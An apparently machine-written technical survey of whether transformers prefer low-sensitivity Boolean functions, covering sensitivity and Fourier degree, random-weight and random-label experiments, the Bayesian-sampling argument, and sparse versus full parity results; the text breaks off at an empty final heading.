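# Low-sensitivity preferences of transformers on Boolean tasks with competing rules

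## Boolean functions, competing rules and how sensitivity is measured

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and gives it one of two labels. Researchers use such functions as small, fully controlled tests of what a neural network tends to learn. They train the network on a set of labelled strings, then test it on other strings. In these tests, transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, whose label seldom changes when a single bit flips. It is less clear whether this tendency also determines which of two particular rules a transformer learns when both fit the training data equally well.

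Suppose that every training string begins with a 1. One rule copies the second bit. Another answers 1 when the first two bits contain an even number of ones. Both rules give every training string the same label, because the number of ones is even exactly when the second bit is 1. (If the parity rule answered 1 for odd counts instead, it would match the reverse of the second bit on these strings, which is the same situation with the labels swapped.) The two rules disagree on every string that begins with 0. Two other rules on the first two bits also fit the training data.

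| First two bits | In training? | Copy bit 2 | Even parity of bits 1 and 2 | Bit 1 AND bit 2 | "If bit 1, then bit 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Competing rules are functions that agree on all or almost all of the training data but differ on other inputs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, treat a frozen first bit, one that has the same value throughout training, as the basic case. They write the two bit values as +1 and −1, so that parity becomes a product. When x₁ = 1, the rules x₁x₂ and x₂ are therefore identical. The number of competing rules grows very fast with the length of the string. With ten bits and the first one frozen, 512 strings stay out of training, and each can take either label, so 2⁵¹²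 functions fit the training data perfectly. The training set also contains no two strings that differ only in bit 1, so it gives no evidence on whether bit 1 matters. Which of these functions a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the preferences that come from its architecture and training procedure.

### How a transformer reads a bit string

A transformer assigns each bit a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector for the bit's position, so a 1 in third place and a 1 in ninth place start with different vectors. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads compute, for each position, positive weights that sum to one over all positions, and take the weighted average of the linearly transformed vectors. A small feed-forward network processes the result, and layer normalisation rescales it.

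Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, get a label from a transformer by putting an end marker after the last bit and computing one number from the final vector at that marker. The label is 1 if the number is at or above a fixed positive margin, and 0 if it is at or below minus the margin. If the number falls in between, the string gets no label. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, add a special classification marker for the same purpose. A transformer with fixed weights that labels every string of length n therefore computes one of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions on n bits, and one can measure its sensitivity in the same way as for any other Boolean function.

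### Sensitivity at one input and over all inputs

The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of bits of x that, when flipped individually, change the label. The three-bit majority function, which outputs 1 when the input has more ones than zeros, is small enough to work out in full.

| Input | Label | Bits whose flip changes the label | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | none | 0 |
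| 001 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | none | 0 |

Average sensitivity is the mean of the last column over all 2ⁿ inputs, which here is 12/8, or 1.5. The maximum sensitivity is 2 and the minimum is 0. Dividing the average by n gives the normalised sensitivity, which is 0.5 here and lies between 0 and 1 for any n. Bhattamishra and colleagues use it to compare strings of different lengths, and point out that it is the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a randomly chosen input changes the label.

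The sensitivity profile lists how many inputs have each sensitivity from 0 to n, a distribution that the average does not show. For 3-bit majority, the profile is (2, 0, 6, 0), because two inputs have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2.

Average sensitivity is also called total influence. O'Donnell (2021), the standard textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, defines the influence of a bit as the fraction of inputs at which flipping that bit changes the label, and total influence as the sum of the influences of all n bits. This sum equals average sensitivity because it counts the same label-changing flips, grouped by bit instead of by input. In 3-bit majority, each bit has influence 1/2, because flipping it changes the label exactly when the other two bits differ, so the total is again 1.5.

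Among the four rules that fit the frozen-bit data, the even parity has average sensitivity 2, since flipping either of its bits always changes the label. Copying bit 2, the AND rule and the "if" rule all have average sensitivity 1. A learner that only minimised average sensitivity would reject the parity but have no basis for choosing among the other three. These three differ in their sensitivity at individual inputs. The copying rule has sensitivity 1 at every input, while the AND of two bits has sensitivity 2 at 11, 1 at 01 and 10, and 0 at 00.

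### Values for standard functions

A few functions recur in this literature. Full parity uses all n input bits, while k-bit sparse parity uses only k of them. A dictator function copies one input bit, and the dictator that copies the first bit is called FIRST. The minima and maxima for parities, dictators and majority follow Kövér and colleagues.

| Function | Average sensitivity | At n = 41 | Minimum | Maximum |
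|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | n | 41 | n | n |
| k-bit parity | k | k | k | k |
| Dictator, such as FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority (n odd) | about √(2n/π) | 5.14 | 0 | (n + 1)/2 |
| AND of n bits | 2n/2ⁿ | about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | n |
| Uniformly random function | n/2 in expectation | 20.5 | varies | varies |

The entry for majority comes from the probability that one voter decides the outcome. This happens when the other n − 1 votes split evenly, which for odd n has probability equal to the binomial coefficient "n − 1 choose (n − 1)/2" divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying by n gives an average sensitivity of 5.14 at n = 41, against 5.11 from the square-root approximation. About 24 per cent of the 41-bit strings are as close to a tie as an odd length allows and have sensitivity 21, while the remaining 76 per cent have sensitivity 0. O'Donnell also shows that majority has the highest average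 sensitivity of any monotone function, meaning one in which turning a 0 into a 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0.

For AND, the all-ones string has sensitivity n, and each of the n strings with a single zero has sensitivity 1. Every other string has sensitivity 0. The average over all 2ⁿ inputs is therefore 2n/2ⁿ, which is very small for large n.

A uniformly random function gets its label for each string from a fair coin, so a string and its neighbour have different labels with probability 1/2. The normalised sensitivity of such a function averages 1/2 and is almost always very close to it, with a standard deviation of about 0.00015 at n = 20. Nearly all Boolean functions on 20 bits therefore have about the same sensitivity, and every other function in the table is extremely rare. This is the baseline for experiments on networks with random weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that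 if such networks represented all Boolean functions equally often, their normalised sensitivities would cluster around 1/2.

### Measuring a network

Computing the average sensitivity exactly requires the network's label for all 2ⁿ strings, about a million at n = 20 and about a trillion at n = 40. For strings longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues instead average the sensitivity over 10,000 random strings. The share of bits that change the label when flipped is between 0 and 1 for each string, so the standard error of the normalised average is at most 0.005.

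Sampling is much worse at finding the maximum, or any rare feature of the profile. Under AND, only 41 of the roughly one trillion 40-bit strings have non-zero sensitivity, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. The resulting estimate of zero would be very nearly right for the average, but the maximum is 40.

A network's raw output is also a real number rather than a label. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, handle this by replacing the count of label changes with a sum of squared changes in the output, scaled so that it agrees with the count whenever the outputs are exactly +1 and −1. Under this definition the function that returns the mean of the n bits has average sensitivity 1/n. (They need the real-valued version to connect sensitivity with training, where they prove that highly sensitive transformers on long inputs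 are fragile under tiny changes to their weights.)

Measuring sensitivity on inputs other than bit strings requires further choices. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, replace bit flips with random changes to single tokens, the units in which a model reads text or images. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that the theory of average sensitivity is hard to extend to real-valued functions, and that the measure fits the behaviour of language models poorly because the first and last tokens consistently have the most influence. The second criticism partly applies to bit strings too. Average sensitivity is a sum over positions, so it is the same for a function that copies the first bit as for one that copies the twentieth, although a transformer may not learn the two equally easily. Still, the definition is unambiguous for functions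 that output one of two labels, which is a good reason to study the question on those functions first.

### The Fourier expansion and degree

Sensitivity has an algebraic side, and it is easiest to see with bits and labels written as +1 and −1. The usual convention turns 0 into +1 and 1 into −1. The product of some set of bits is then +1 if the set contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number, so products are parities. Every function on bits is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. That sum is its Fourier expansion, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. For 3-bit majority the expansion is

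Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The majority of three inputs, each +1 or −1, can be written as (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. This gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 when all three inputs are +1, and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 when one of them is −1. The four coefficients are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. Their squares add up to 1, as they do for every function whose outputs are +1 and −1.

The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest parity in its expansion. The 3-bit majority function has degree 3 because its expansion includes the term x₁x₂x₃. A dictator has degree 1 and a k-bit parity has degree k.

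Average sensitivity can be read off the same coefficients:

average sensitivity = the sum, over all sets of bits S, of |S| × (coefficient of S)².

For majority, the three single bits contribute 1 × 1/4 each and the triple contributes 3 × 1/4, which makes 1.5 once more.

*Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) gives a short proof. It starts with half the difference between the value of f with bit i at +1 and its value with bit i at −1. This half-difference is +1 or −1 where flipping bit i changes the label and 0 where it does not, so the average of its square is the influence of bit i. In the expansion, taking the half-difference deletes every term without xᵢ and removes xᵢ from the rest. For majority with i = 1, this leaves (1 − x₂x₃)/2, which is 1 when the other two voters disagree and 0 when they agree. The average of the square also equals the sum of the squared coefficients that remain,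 so the influence of bit i is the total squared weight on sets that contain i. Summing over all bits counts each set S |S| times, once for each member.

The squared coefficients add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Average sensitivity is the average size of a parity drawn with those probabilities, and therefore never exceeds the degree.

### Three measures that come apart

A function that depends on at most k of its bits, a k-junta, has degree at most k and average sensitivity at most k. But a function with low average sensitivity can still have high degree and many relevant bits. The AND of n bits, for example, depends on all n. Its expansion gives every non-empty set of bits a coefficient of size 2¹⁻ⁿ, including the set of all n, so its degree is n, the highest possible. Yet nearly all the squared weight is on the constant term. At n = 10 the constant term has 99.6 per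 cent of the weight, and the average sensitivity is about 0.02. Full parity also has degree n and n relevant bits, but its average sensitivity is n, the maximum, so degree and the number of relevant bits do not determine average sensitivity.

Low degree does imply few relevant bits, since O'Donnell proves that a Boolean function of degree k depends on at most k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ bits. Low average sensitivity implies something weaker. By a theorem of Ehud Friedgut, a function with low average sensitivity must agree on most inputs with some function that has few relevant bits. AND, for example, agrees on almost all inputs with the function that always outputs 0.

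Maximum sensitivity is much more closely tied to degree than average sensitivity is. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that maximum sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree, settling a problem that had been open for about thirty years. AND is consistent with this bound because its maximum sensitivity is n, reached at a single input. The claim that transformers prefer "low sensitivity" therefore means rather different things for the average and the maximum. Most experimental papers measure the average.

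The profile can also reverse a ranking based on average sensitivity. FIRST has an average sensitivity of 1 and majority has roughly √(2n/π), so FIRST is simpler by that measure. But FIRST has no inputs of sensitivity 0, while majority has exponentially many. Kövér and colleagues use the number of such inputs as their main quantity, and by that count majority is simpler.

### A general preference and a specific prediction

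Bhattamishra and colleagues claim that transformers in general lean towards functions of low sensitivity, and do so more strongly than LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the input one symbol at a time. Their claim is about which functions networks tend to compute, out of all Boolean functions. It would be a different and stronger claim to say that a transformer will adopt the less sensitive of two rules that both fit its training data.

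The frozen-bit example shows how much stronger the specific prediction is than the claim of a general preference for low sensitivity. On 20-bit strings, the copying rule has normalised sensitivity 0.05 and the two-bit parity has 0.1, while almost every other function has about 0.5. A network could strongly prefer low sensitivity in general and still adopt the parity, because both rules are far less sensitive than the typical function. The specific prediction holds only if the preference is fine enough to separate 0.05 from 0.1 and no competing influence outweighs it.

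Degree could also explain a preference for the copying rule, which has a lower degree than the parity. It also separates the copying rule from the AND and "if" rules, which have the same average sensitivity as copying but degree 2. Abbe and colleagues propose that networks learn the minimum-degree interpolator, the fitting function with the least weight on large parities. Both accounts predict that a network will copy bit 2, so this result cannot distinguish between them. Testing sensitivity as a predictor requires competing rules that differ in sensitivity but have equal degree, or for which degree favours the more sensitive rule. It also requires checking the network's labels on the inputs where the rules disagree, since the network may have learned neither rule.

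## The preference in untrained networks and in networks fitted to random labels

The claim that transformers tend towards low sensitivity comes from experiments that Bhattamishra and colleagues first posted in 2022 and published at the ACL conference in July 2023. They measured average sensitivity in untrained networks with random weights and in networks trained to fit labels chosen by coin flips. Neither case has a correct rule to learn, so any regularity in the resulting functions comes from the networks and the training procedure. Sensitivities below are normalised unless stated otherwise.

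### Untrained networks

Drawing a transformer's weights at random many times gives a distribution over Boolean functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the weights from four distributions. Two were very wide, one uniform between −10 and 10 and the other normal with standard deviation 10. The other two were the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialisation, a usual starting point for training, which makes the weights smaller as the network gets wider. In the normal version, the standard deviation is 1/√d for a network with d hidden units, or about 0.06 at d = 256. The standard deviation of 10 is more than a hundred times as large.

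Most of the results are for 20-bit strings, although the tested lengths run from 5 to 200. Each combination of depth, width and other settings has between 75 and 1,000 sampled networks, depending on how much computation they required. The baseline is 1/2, the value for random functions.

When weights are drawn from a wide range, most of the transformers have very low sensitivity. The LSTMs are much more sensitive, but still less sensitive than a random function. This large gap appears with weights that nobody would use to start training. With Xavier initialization, the gap mostly disappears: both architectures have low sensitivity, and the transformers' is only somewhat lower.

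When weights are drawn uniformly from a wide range, adding layers makes sensitive functions more likely in both transformers and recurrent networks, but even 12-layer transformers are heavily skewed towards low sensitivity compared with one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers also become less sensitive as they get wider and as the strings get longer, while LSTMs stay quite sensitive even at 200 bits. Kövér and colleagues measured whole sensitivity profiles on 100-bit strings and found the same skew in transformers under all four kinds of initialisation.

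Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for full parity directly. On 5-bit strings there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, Boolean functions. About one in 30,000 of 10 million small LSTMs with uniform random weights computed parity, which is about 140,000 times more often than if functions were sampled uniformly. None of 10 million transformers did. This implies that parity is at least about a hundred times rarer among these transformers than among the LSTMs. It does not show that parity is rarer than under uniform sampling, because 10 million functions drawn uniformly at random would almost certainly not include it either.

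The explanation offered for the skew is tentative. Attention in the random transformers looked like "hard attention", in which a head puts all its weight on one position, and theoretical work shows that hard-attention transformers can compute only functions of low average sensitivity. Large random weights bring attention closer to this pattern, so the explanation would fit the results for widely distributed weights better than those for Xavier initialization.

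### Three other measures of complexity

The skew may have little to do with sensitivity in particular. In an appendix, Bhattamishra and colleagues computed three other measures for 200,000 random networks on 7-bit strings, where all 128 inputs can be checked. The networks had one to eight layers, widths from 8 to 768, and weights drawn uniformly from a wide range.

- Expression size is the number of operators and operands in the smallest formula for the function written as an OR of ANDs.
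- Entropy measures how evenly the two labels are split over all inputs. It is 0 for a constant function and 1 bit for an even split.
- The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs at which at least one single-bit flip changes the label.

All three correlate with sensitivity, and according to the paper, random transformers are more biased towards low complexity in general. The results from untrained networks therefore cannot show that sensitivity in particular is the property that matters.

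The measures also rank particular rules differently, including those in the frozen-bit example. Copying bit 2 and the AND of bits 1 and 2 have the same average sensitivity. AND is simpler by entropy (0.81 bits against 1) and by critical sample ratio (3/4 against 1), but copying has the shorter formula. Copying and two-bit parity have the same entropy and critical sample ratio, and differ only in sensitivity and formula size. These differences are compatible with a strong correlation across 200,000 random networks, because most of those networks compute nothing like a two-bit rule.

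The correlation with entropy raises a more specific concern, that many random transformers may have low sensitivity simply because they give nearly every string the same label. In the Fourier formula for average sensitivity, the squared weight of each non-constant term is multiplied by at least 1, so the unnormalised average sensitivity is at least the total squared weight on those terms. If a share p of the strings has label 1, that total is 4p(1 − p). A function with an even split of labels must then have average sensitivity of at least 1, which is 0.05 after normalisation at n = 20. A 20-bit network with normalised sensitivity 0.01 must give the same label to about 95 per cent of strings or more. Such a network would be useless on any training set with balanced labels.

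### Networks fitted to random labels

The second experiment excludes the nearly constant functions by requiring the networks to fit data. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of 40 bits and labeled each by coin flip. They then trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size, starting from Xavier normal weights, until the networks made no errors on the strings. They repeated this on 20 datasets with 100 runs for each architecture, and estimated sensitivity after every pass through the data.

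Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers ended much lower than the LSTMs. The final transformers were also less sensitive in a separate measurement, which used 15 datasets with 100 trained models each.

The paper interprets the rise in sensitivity as a sign that networks learn simpler patterns first, which agrees with earlier findings for feed-forward networks. The starting point may explain part of the rise. With Xavier initialization, both architectures start at low sensitivity, and a nearly constant function gets about half of the random labels wrong, so sensitivity had little room to move except upwards.

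The final gap is harder to dismiss, because the training data barely constrain sensitivity. Two random 40-bit strings differ in about 20 places, and even the closest of the other 999 training strings typically differs from a given one in about ten. The training set will practically never contain two strings that are one flip apart, so it gives no direct evidence of whether a flip changes the label. A function that memorised the 1,000 strings and answered 0 everywhere else would have a normalised sensitivity of about one in a billion, but almost all functions that fit the data have a sensitivity very close to 1/2. A network's sensitivity within this range depends on its inductive bias, which evidently differs between the two architectures.

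Transformers prefer functions with low average sensitivity, but they do not minimise it. If they did, they would end up near the memorising function, and their sensitivity would hardly rise. The preference competes with other factors, such as which functions are easy to build from attention and small feed-forward networks.

### The argument from untrained to trained networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues connect the two experiments with a Bayesian argument. It goes as follows.

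1. Random weights give each function f a probability P(f), the chance that an untrained network computes it. Treat this as a prior.
2. Let S be a training set. Suppose one kept drawing random networks and threw away every network that made an error on S. By Bayes' rule, a function that fits S would then turn up with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that do not fit would have probability 0.
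3. P(S) is the same for every fitting function, so the differences between them come entirely from the prior. If the prior favours low sensitivity, the surviving functions should have low sensitivity too.
4. Nobody trains networks by drawing and discarding. But if gradient training finds each function about as often as this procedure would, trained networks inherit the same preference.

The argument predicts that if two competing rules both fit the training data, conditioning on that data leaves the odds between them unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 in a million random transformers compute the copying rule and 100 compute the two-bit parity. Both rules fit the frozen-bit data, so the odds stay at four to one in favor of copying. Sensitivity does not appear in this calculation, so it would matter only if less sensitive functions reliably had higher prior probability.

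The histograms of untrained networks show the total probability at each level of sensitivity, not the probability of each function. This total is the number of functions at that level multiplied by their average probability. On two bits, for example, 12 of the 16 functions, including the copying rule and AND, have a normalised sensitivity of 1/2, so a histogram puts them all in one bar. Since low-sensitivity functions are extremely rare among all functions on 20 bits, a strong skew towards low sensitivity means that they are on average far more probable than others. But the histogram does not show how the probability is divided among them, and the nearly constant functions could account for most of it.

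The comparison also depends on which prior is used. Training starts from Xavier weights, and untrained transformers and LSTMs with those weights differ only a little in sensitivity. After training from Xavier weights to fit random labels, they differ a lot. The random-label experiment used longer strings, which may explain some of the increase. The rest must come from restricting the prior to functions that fit the data, or from training itself.

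Filtering untrained networks down to those that fit a set of random labels removes almost all of them. A fixed set of 1,000 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, whose prior probabilities add up to 1, so a labelling chosen by coin flips has an average prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹. Step 2 is a theorem, but it concerns networks so rare that no sample of 1,000 random transformers could show what they look like. The typical untrained transformer has low sensitivity, but it is an extrapolation to say that the one in 10³⁰¹ that fits the labels does too.

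### Does training sample from the prior?

The assumption in step 4 comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), which examines whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds particular functions as often as random sampling would. SGD is the basic training method for neural networks. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

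In their main experiment they trained a feed-forward network up to a million times to sort 10,000 images of handwritten digits into even and odd. They identified each trained network by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is impossible, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of very wide random networks, to estimate how likely such a network is to compute each function. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that turned up under both methods accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs. The pattern also held for convolutional networks, for several variants of SGD, and reasonably well for an LSTM on film reviews.

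Mingard and colleagues did not test transformers, and their test images came from the same source as the training images, whereas competing rules disagree on inputs unlike anything in training. The factor of ten is also tiny next to 10³⁰ possible functions, but it could decide which of two rules training prefers. If the prior favoured the copying rule over parity by four to one, training could match the prior about as well as in these experiments and still prefer parity.

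Later work has treated the assumption as an approximation whose accuracy varies. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the exact version "likely false" for real networks. They defend a weaker version, in which training lands in each low-error region of parameter space in proportion to that region's prior probability, but does not sample fairly within it. They also suggest that Adam, a common variant of SGD that rescales each weight's updates, partly undoes the architecture's preference for simple functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained with Adam, but Mingard and colleagues found good agreement for Adam on images, so this suggestion needs a direct test.

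Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In their account, the weights settle locally into a modified Bayesian distribution, which gives the data a different amount of influence than Bayes' rule does and accounts for regions that training cannot easily reach. This supports the idea that training resembles Bayesian sampling, but it also gives a reason they might differ, since a function could have a large prior probability and still be hard to reach.

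*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) disproves the assumption in one setting, matrix factorisation, which is a standard simplified model of a neural network. It proves that when the network is wide compared with its depth, randomly chosen weights that fit the data generalise poorly, and gradient descent is necessary for good results. More broadly, the paper concludes that the need for gradient descent may depend on the balance of width and depth. Transformers are very different from this model, but the result rules out any general theorem that training and sampling agree.

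*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives the most direct recent measurement. The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise well because, of all the weight settings that fit the training data, the great majority generalise well. The researchers studied small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate the typical test accuracy of a randomly chosen network that fits the training data perfectly, and compared it with the test accuracy of the same architecture after gradient training. The table gives test accuracy for their base model, in per cent.

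| Training images | Digits: random fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap shrinks as the data grow, as it did in most of the other cases that Pakman and colleagues tried, but at 600 images gradient training was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points across all their models. They interpret this to mean that architecture and optimiser both contribute, and that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. This complicates step 4 for competing rules, because even a large training set with a frozen bit contains no evidence about the half of the inputs on which the rules differ.

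Some work examines whether transformers' initial preferences survive training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that trained models keep a weak but detectable trace of their random starting weights, in the form of hidden dimensions that tend to take unusually large values. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) is more relevant here because it uses Boolean tasks with withheld inputs. When the initial attention weights were set to favour a chosen pattern, training soon erased the pattern, and the networks did poorly on the withheld inputs. Building the same pattern into the attention mask, which controls which positions a head can read, made it last and improved the results. If training sampled faithfully from the starting distribution, changing that distribution should have changed the outcome. The architecture seems to have a more lasting effect than the starting weights.

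The last step is a reasonable guess about the general direction of the bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) also cites work on untrained networks as evidence that architecture alone can explain a preference for simple functions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) leans towards the volume hypothesis but acknowledges that gradient descent has further biases. No paper in this group has shown that transformers find Boolean functions at the rates the prior predicts. Bhattamishra and colleagues write only that training "could be" biased towards low sensitivity as a result. Hahn and Rofin give a separate reason to expect such a bias, based on the sharpness of sensitive solutions, and their argument does not need the sampling assumption.

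### The negative result on sentiment data

Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for the gap between transformers and LSTMs on real text but did not find it. They trained small networks of one or two layers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SST dataset has about 67,000 training examples, most of them short. The IMDB dataset has much longer reviews, and they used about 22,000 of them for training.

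A word can't be flipped like a bit, so the researchers replaced each word ten times with a random word from the vocabulary and counted how often the predicted label changed. A second measure used the change in the predicted probabilities, and a third added random noise to each word's vector. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, as it had on bit strings. But the transformers were not less sensitive than the LSTMs at the end of training, which the authors list among the results that go against their hypothesis.

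One possible reason is that sentiment labels are not random. If both architectures learn roughly the same correct rule, their final sensitivity will depend mostly on that rule and little on inductive bias. Similarly, the transformers that learned a sparse function correctly on bit strings ended at the sensitivity of that function. The measures may also be unsuitable, since replacing a word at random often produces a sentence unlike any review, and the networks' behaviour on such sentences may be only weakly related to how they process normal text.

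Either explanation would limit the original claim. If the first is right, the architectures should differ mainly where the data leave the answer open. If the second is right, the bit-string results do not carry over to language without a better definition of sensitivity. A useful test would be to fit both architectures to the reviews with random labels and then compare their sensitivity. This is feasible because both can fit about 65,000 randomly labelled SST examples, though it takes them much longer than with the true labels.

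### Why random labels do not stage a contest between rules

The random-label experiment does not settle the main question about competing rules, although in both cases the data leave the answer open. The 1,000 labelled strings leave more than a trillion others unlabelled, and each of those can take either label, so an astronomical number of functions fit the data. The experiment records only the average sensitivity of the function the transformer learned, and does not compare that function with a specific alternative that also fits.

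A low average sensitivity could have several explanations. The network may prefer low sensitivity itself, or it may prefer functions of low degree or functions that treat all positions alike, which happen to be less sensitive than most of the alternatives. Each of these preferences would lower the average on random labels, which have no structure that could distinguish between them. For some pairs of rules, however, the preferences would favor different rules.

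Transformers fitted to random labels end up less sensitive than LSTMs fitted to the same data. This result compares two architectures, whereas a task with competing rules tests which rule a single transformer learns. A transformer could be less sensitive than an LSTM on every random dataset and still choose the more sensitive of two simple rules, for instance because attention can compute that rule more easily.

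## Full parity and sparse parity: what transformers learn and fail to learn

Random labels give a network no correct rule to find. When labels do follow a rule, parity gives the clearest contrast in which rules a transformer learns from a limited sample. Full parity on 40 bits has a normalised sensitivity of 1, the maximum, while 4-bit sparse parity on strings of the same length has a sensitivity of 0.1. If low sensitivity makes a function easy for transformers to learn, they should learn sparse parity much more easily.

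Bhattamishra and colleagues created five datasets for each function, with 30,000 random training strings and 10,000 test strings, and tuned the settings of transformers and LSTMs extensively. The transformers had difficulty fitting even the training labels on full parity and did not generalise, but they generalised well on 4-bit parity. The LSTMs learned full parity easily under many settings. On 4-bit parity they reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but their test accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance.

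The two architectures also split a single dataset between them. Bhattamishra and colleagues generated 15,000 strings of 30 bits in which the first bit determines the rule: strings that start with 1 get the label of full parity, and strings that start with 0 get the label of a 4-bit parity. The transformers reached nearly 100 per cent test accuracy on the sparse half and 50 per cent on the other. The LSTMs did the opposite, although they fitted all the training labels. (This is not a contest between competing rules, because the first bit tells the network which rule applies.)

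Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that each task may suit one architecture better. A machine that reads one bit at a time can compute full parity with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". For sparse parity it must also track its position, which takes many more states. A transformer gets position information with every bit, and its attention heads can attend directly to the four bits that determine the answer.

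The contrast depends on length, since both architectures learned both functions up to 20 bits. Full parity has a normalised sensitivity of 1 at every length, so high sensitivity alone does not prevent a transformer from learning a function.

### Other sparse functions, wrong labels and small samples

The same experiments covered dictator functions, sparse majority and random 5-bit juntas. In sparse majority, the label is the majority value of five chosen bits. For a random 5-bit junta, the researchers picked five positions and gave each of the 32 possible bit patterns at those positions a random label.

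| Task | String length | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | 40 | Fail | Learn it |
| 4-bit parity | 40 | Learn it | Memorise the training strings |
| 5-bit majority | 50 to 200 | Near-perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |
| Dictator | 100 to 700 | Near-perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |
| Random 5-bit juntas, 10% wrong labels | 50 | Learn all 10 tested | Below 75% |

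Bhattamishra and colleagues tested every function of three bits on 50-bit strings, and transformers learned them all even though 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong.

Wrong labels generally did surprisingly little harm to transformers. With between 5 and 20 per cent of the training labels flipped on 4-bit parity, the transformers still labelled the clean test strings perfectly. Their training accuracy settled at the share of labels that were correct, which means they applied the rule even to the mislabelled strings. Some began to memorise the wrong labels after much longer training, whereas the LSTMs memorised them from the start.

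This robustness is hard to attribute to a preference for low sensitivity. With 20 per cent noise, a network that fits every label must compute the parity with 6,000 exceptions. Among about a trillion strings, these would change the average sensitivity of 4 by less than one part in a million. Minimising average sensitivity alone would therefore do almost nothing to discourage a network from fitting them. Such exceptions may still be hard for a network to build, but average sensitivity does not measure that difficulty.

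Whether transformers learn sparse parity also depends on the amount of training data. With 2,500 examples of 4-bit parity on 40 bits, transformers could find the rule in fewer than 10,000 training steps. With 1,000 examples, every run memorised the training set instead. With between 5,000 and 10,000 examples, shallow transformers generalised, while some deeper ones memorised.

### Where sensitivity gives the wrong ranking

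Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise well on 5-bit sparse parity with 100-bit strings, although the task's sensitivity suggests it should be easier. The table lists this task alongside two parities that transformers did learn.

| | 4-bit parity, 40 bits | 5-bit parity, 100 bits | Full parity, 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 4 | 5 | 20 |
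| Possible sets of that many bits | 91,390 | 75,287,520 | 1 |
| Learned by transformers? | yes | no | yes |

The task that transformers failed to learn has the lowest normalised sensitivity of the three, which would make it the easiest. Average sensitivity without normalising doesn't explain the failure either. It rises from 4 to 5, but transformers learned full parity on 20 bits, which has an average sensitivity of 20.

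Kövér and colleagues compared functions at the same length by training transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every model trained on majority or FIRST learned it perfectly, but none trained on full parity reached the right sensitivity profile. They report that sparse parities of 5, 10, 20 and 50 bits followed the same pattern as full parity. The transformers therefore learned majority but failed on the 5-bit parity, even though majority has the higher average sensitivity (about 8, against 5). Kövér and colleagues chose model sizes and learning rates at random, so a more careful search might find a transformer that learns the 5-bit parity, but it would still be harder to learn than majority.

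Bhattamishra and colleagues write that the low-sensitivity bias may be related to transformers' success on sparse functions, but that it is "not a direct explanation for their performance".

### The cost of finding the relevant bits

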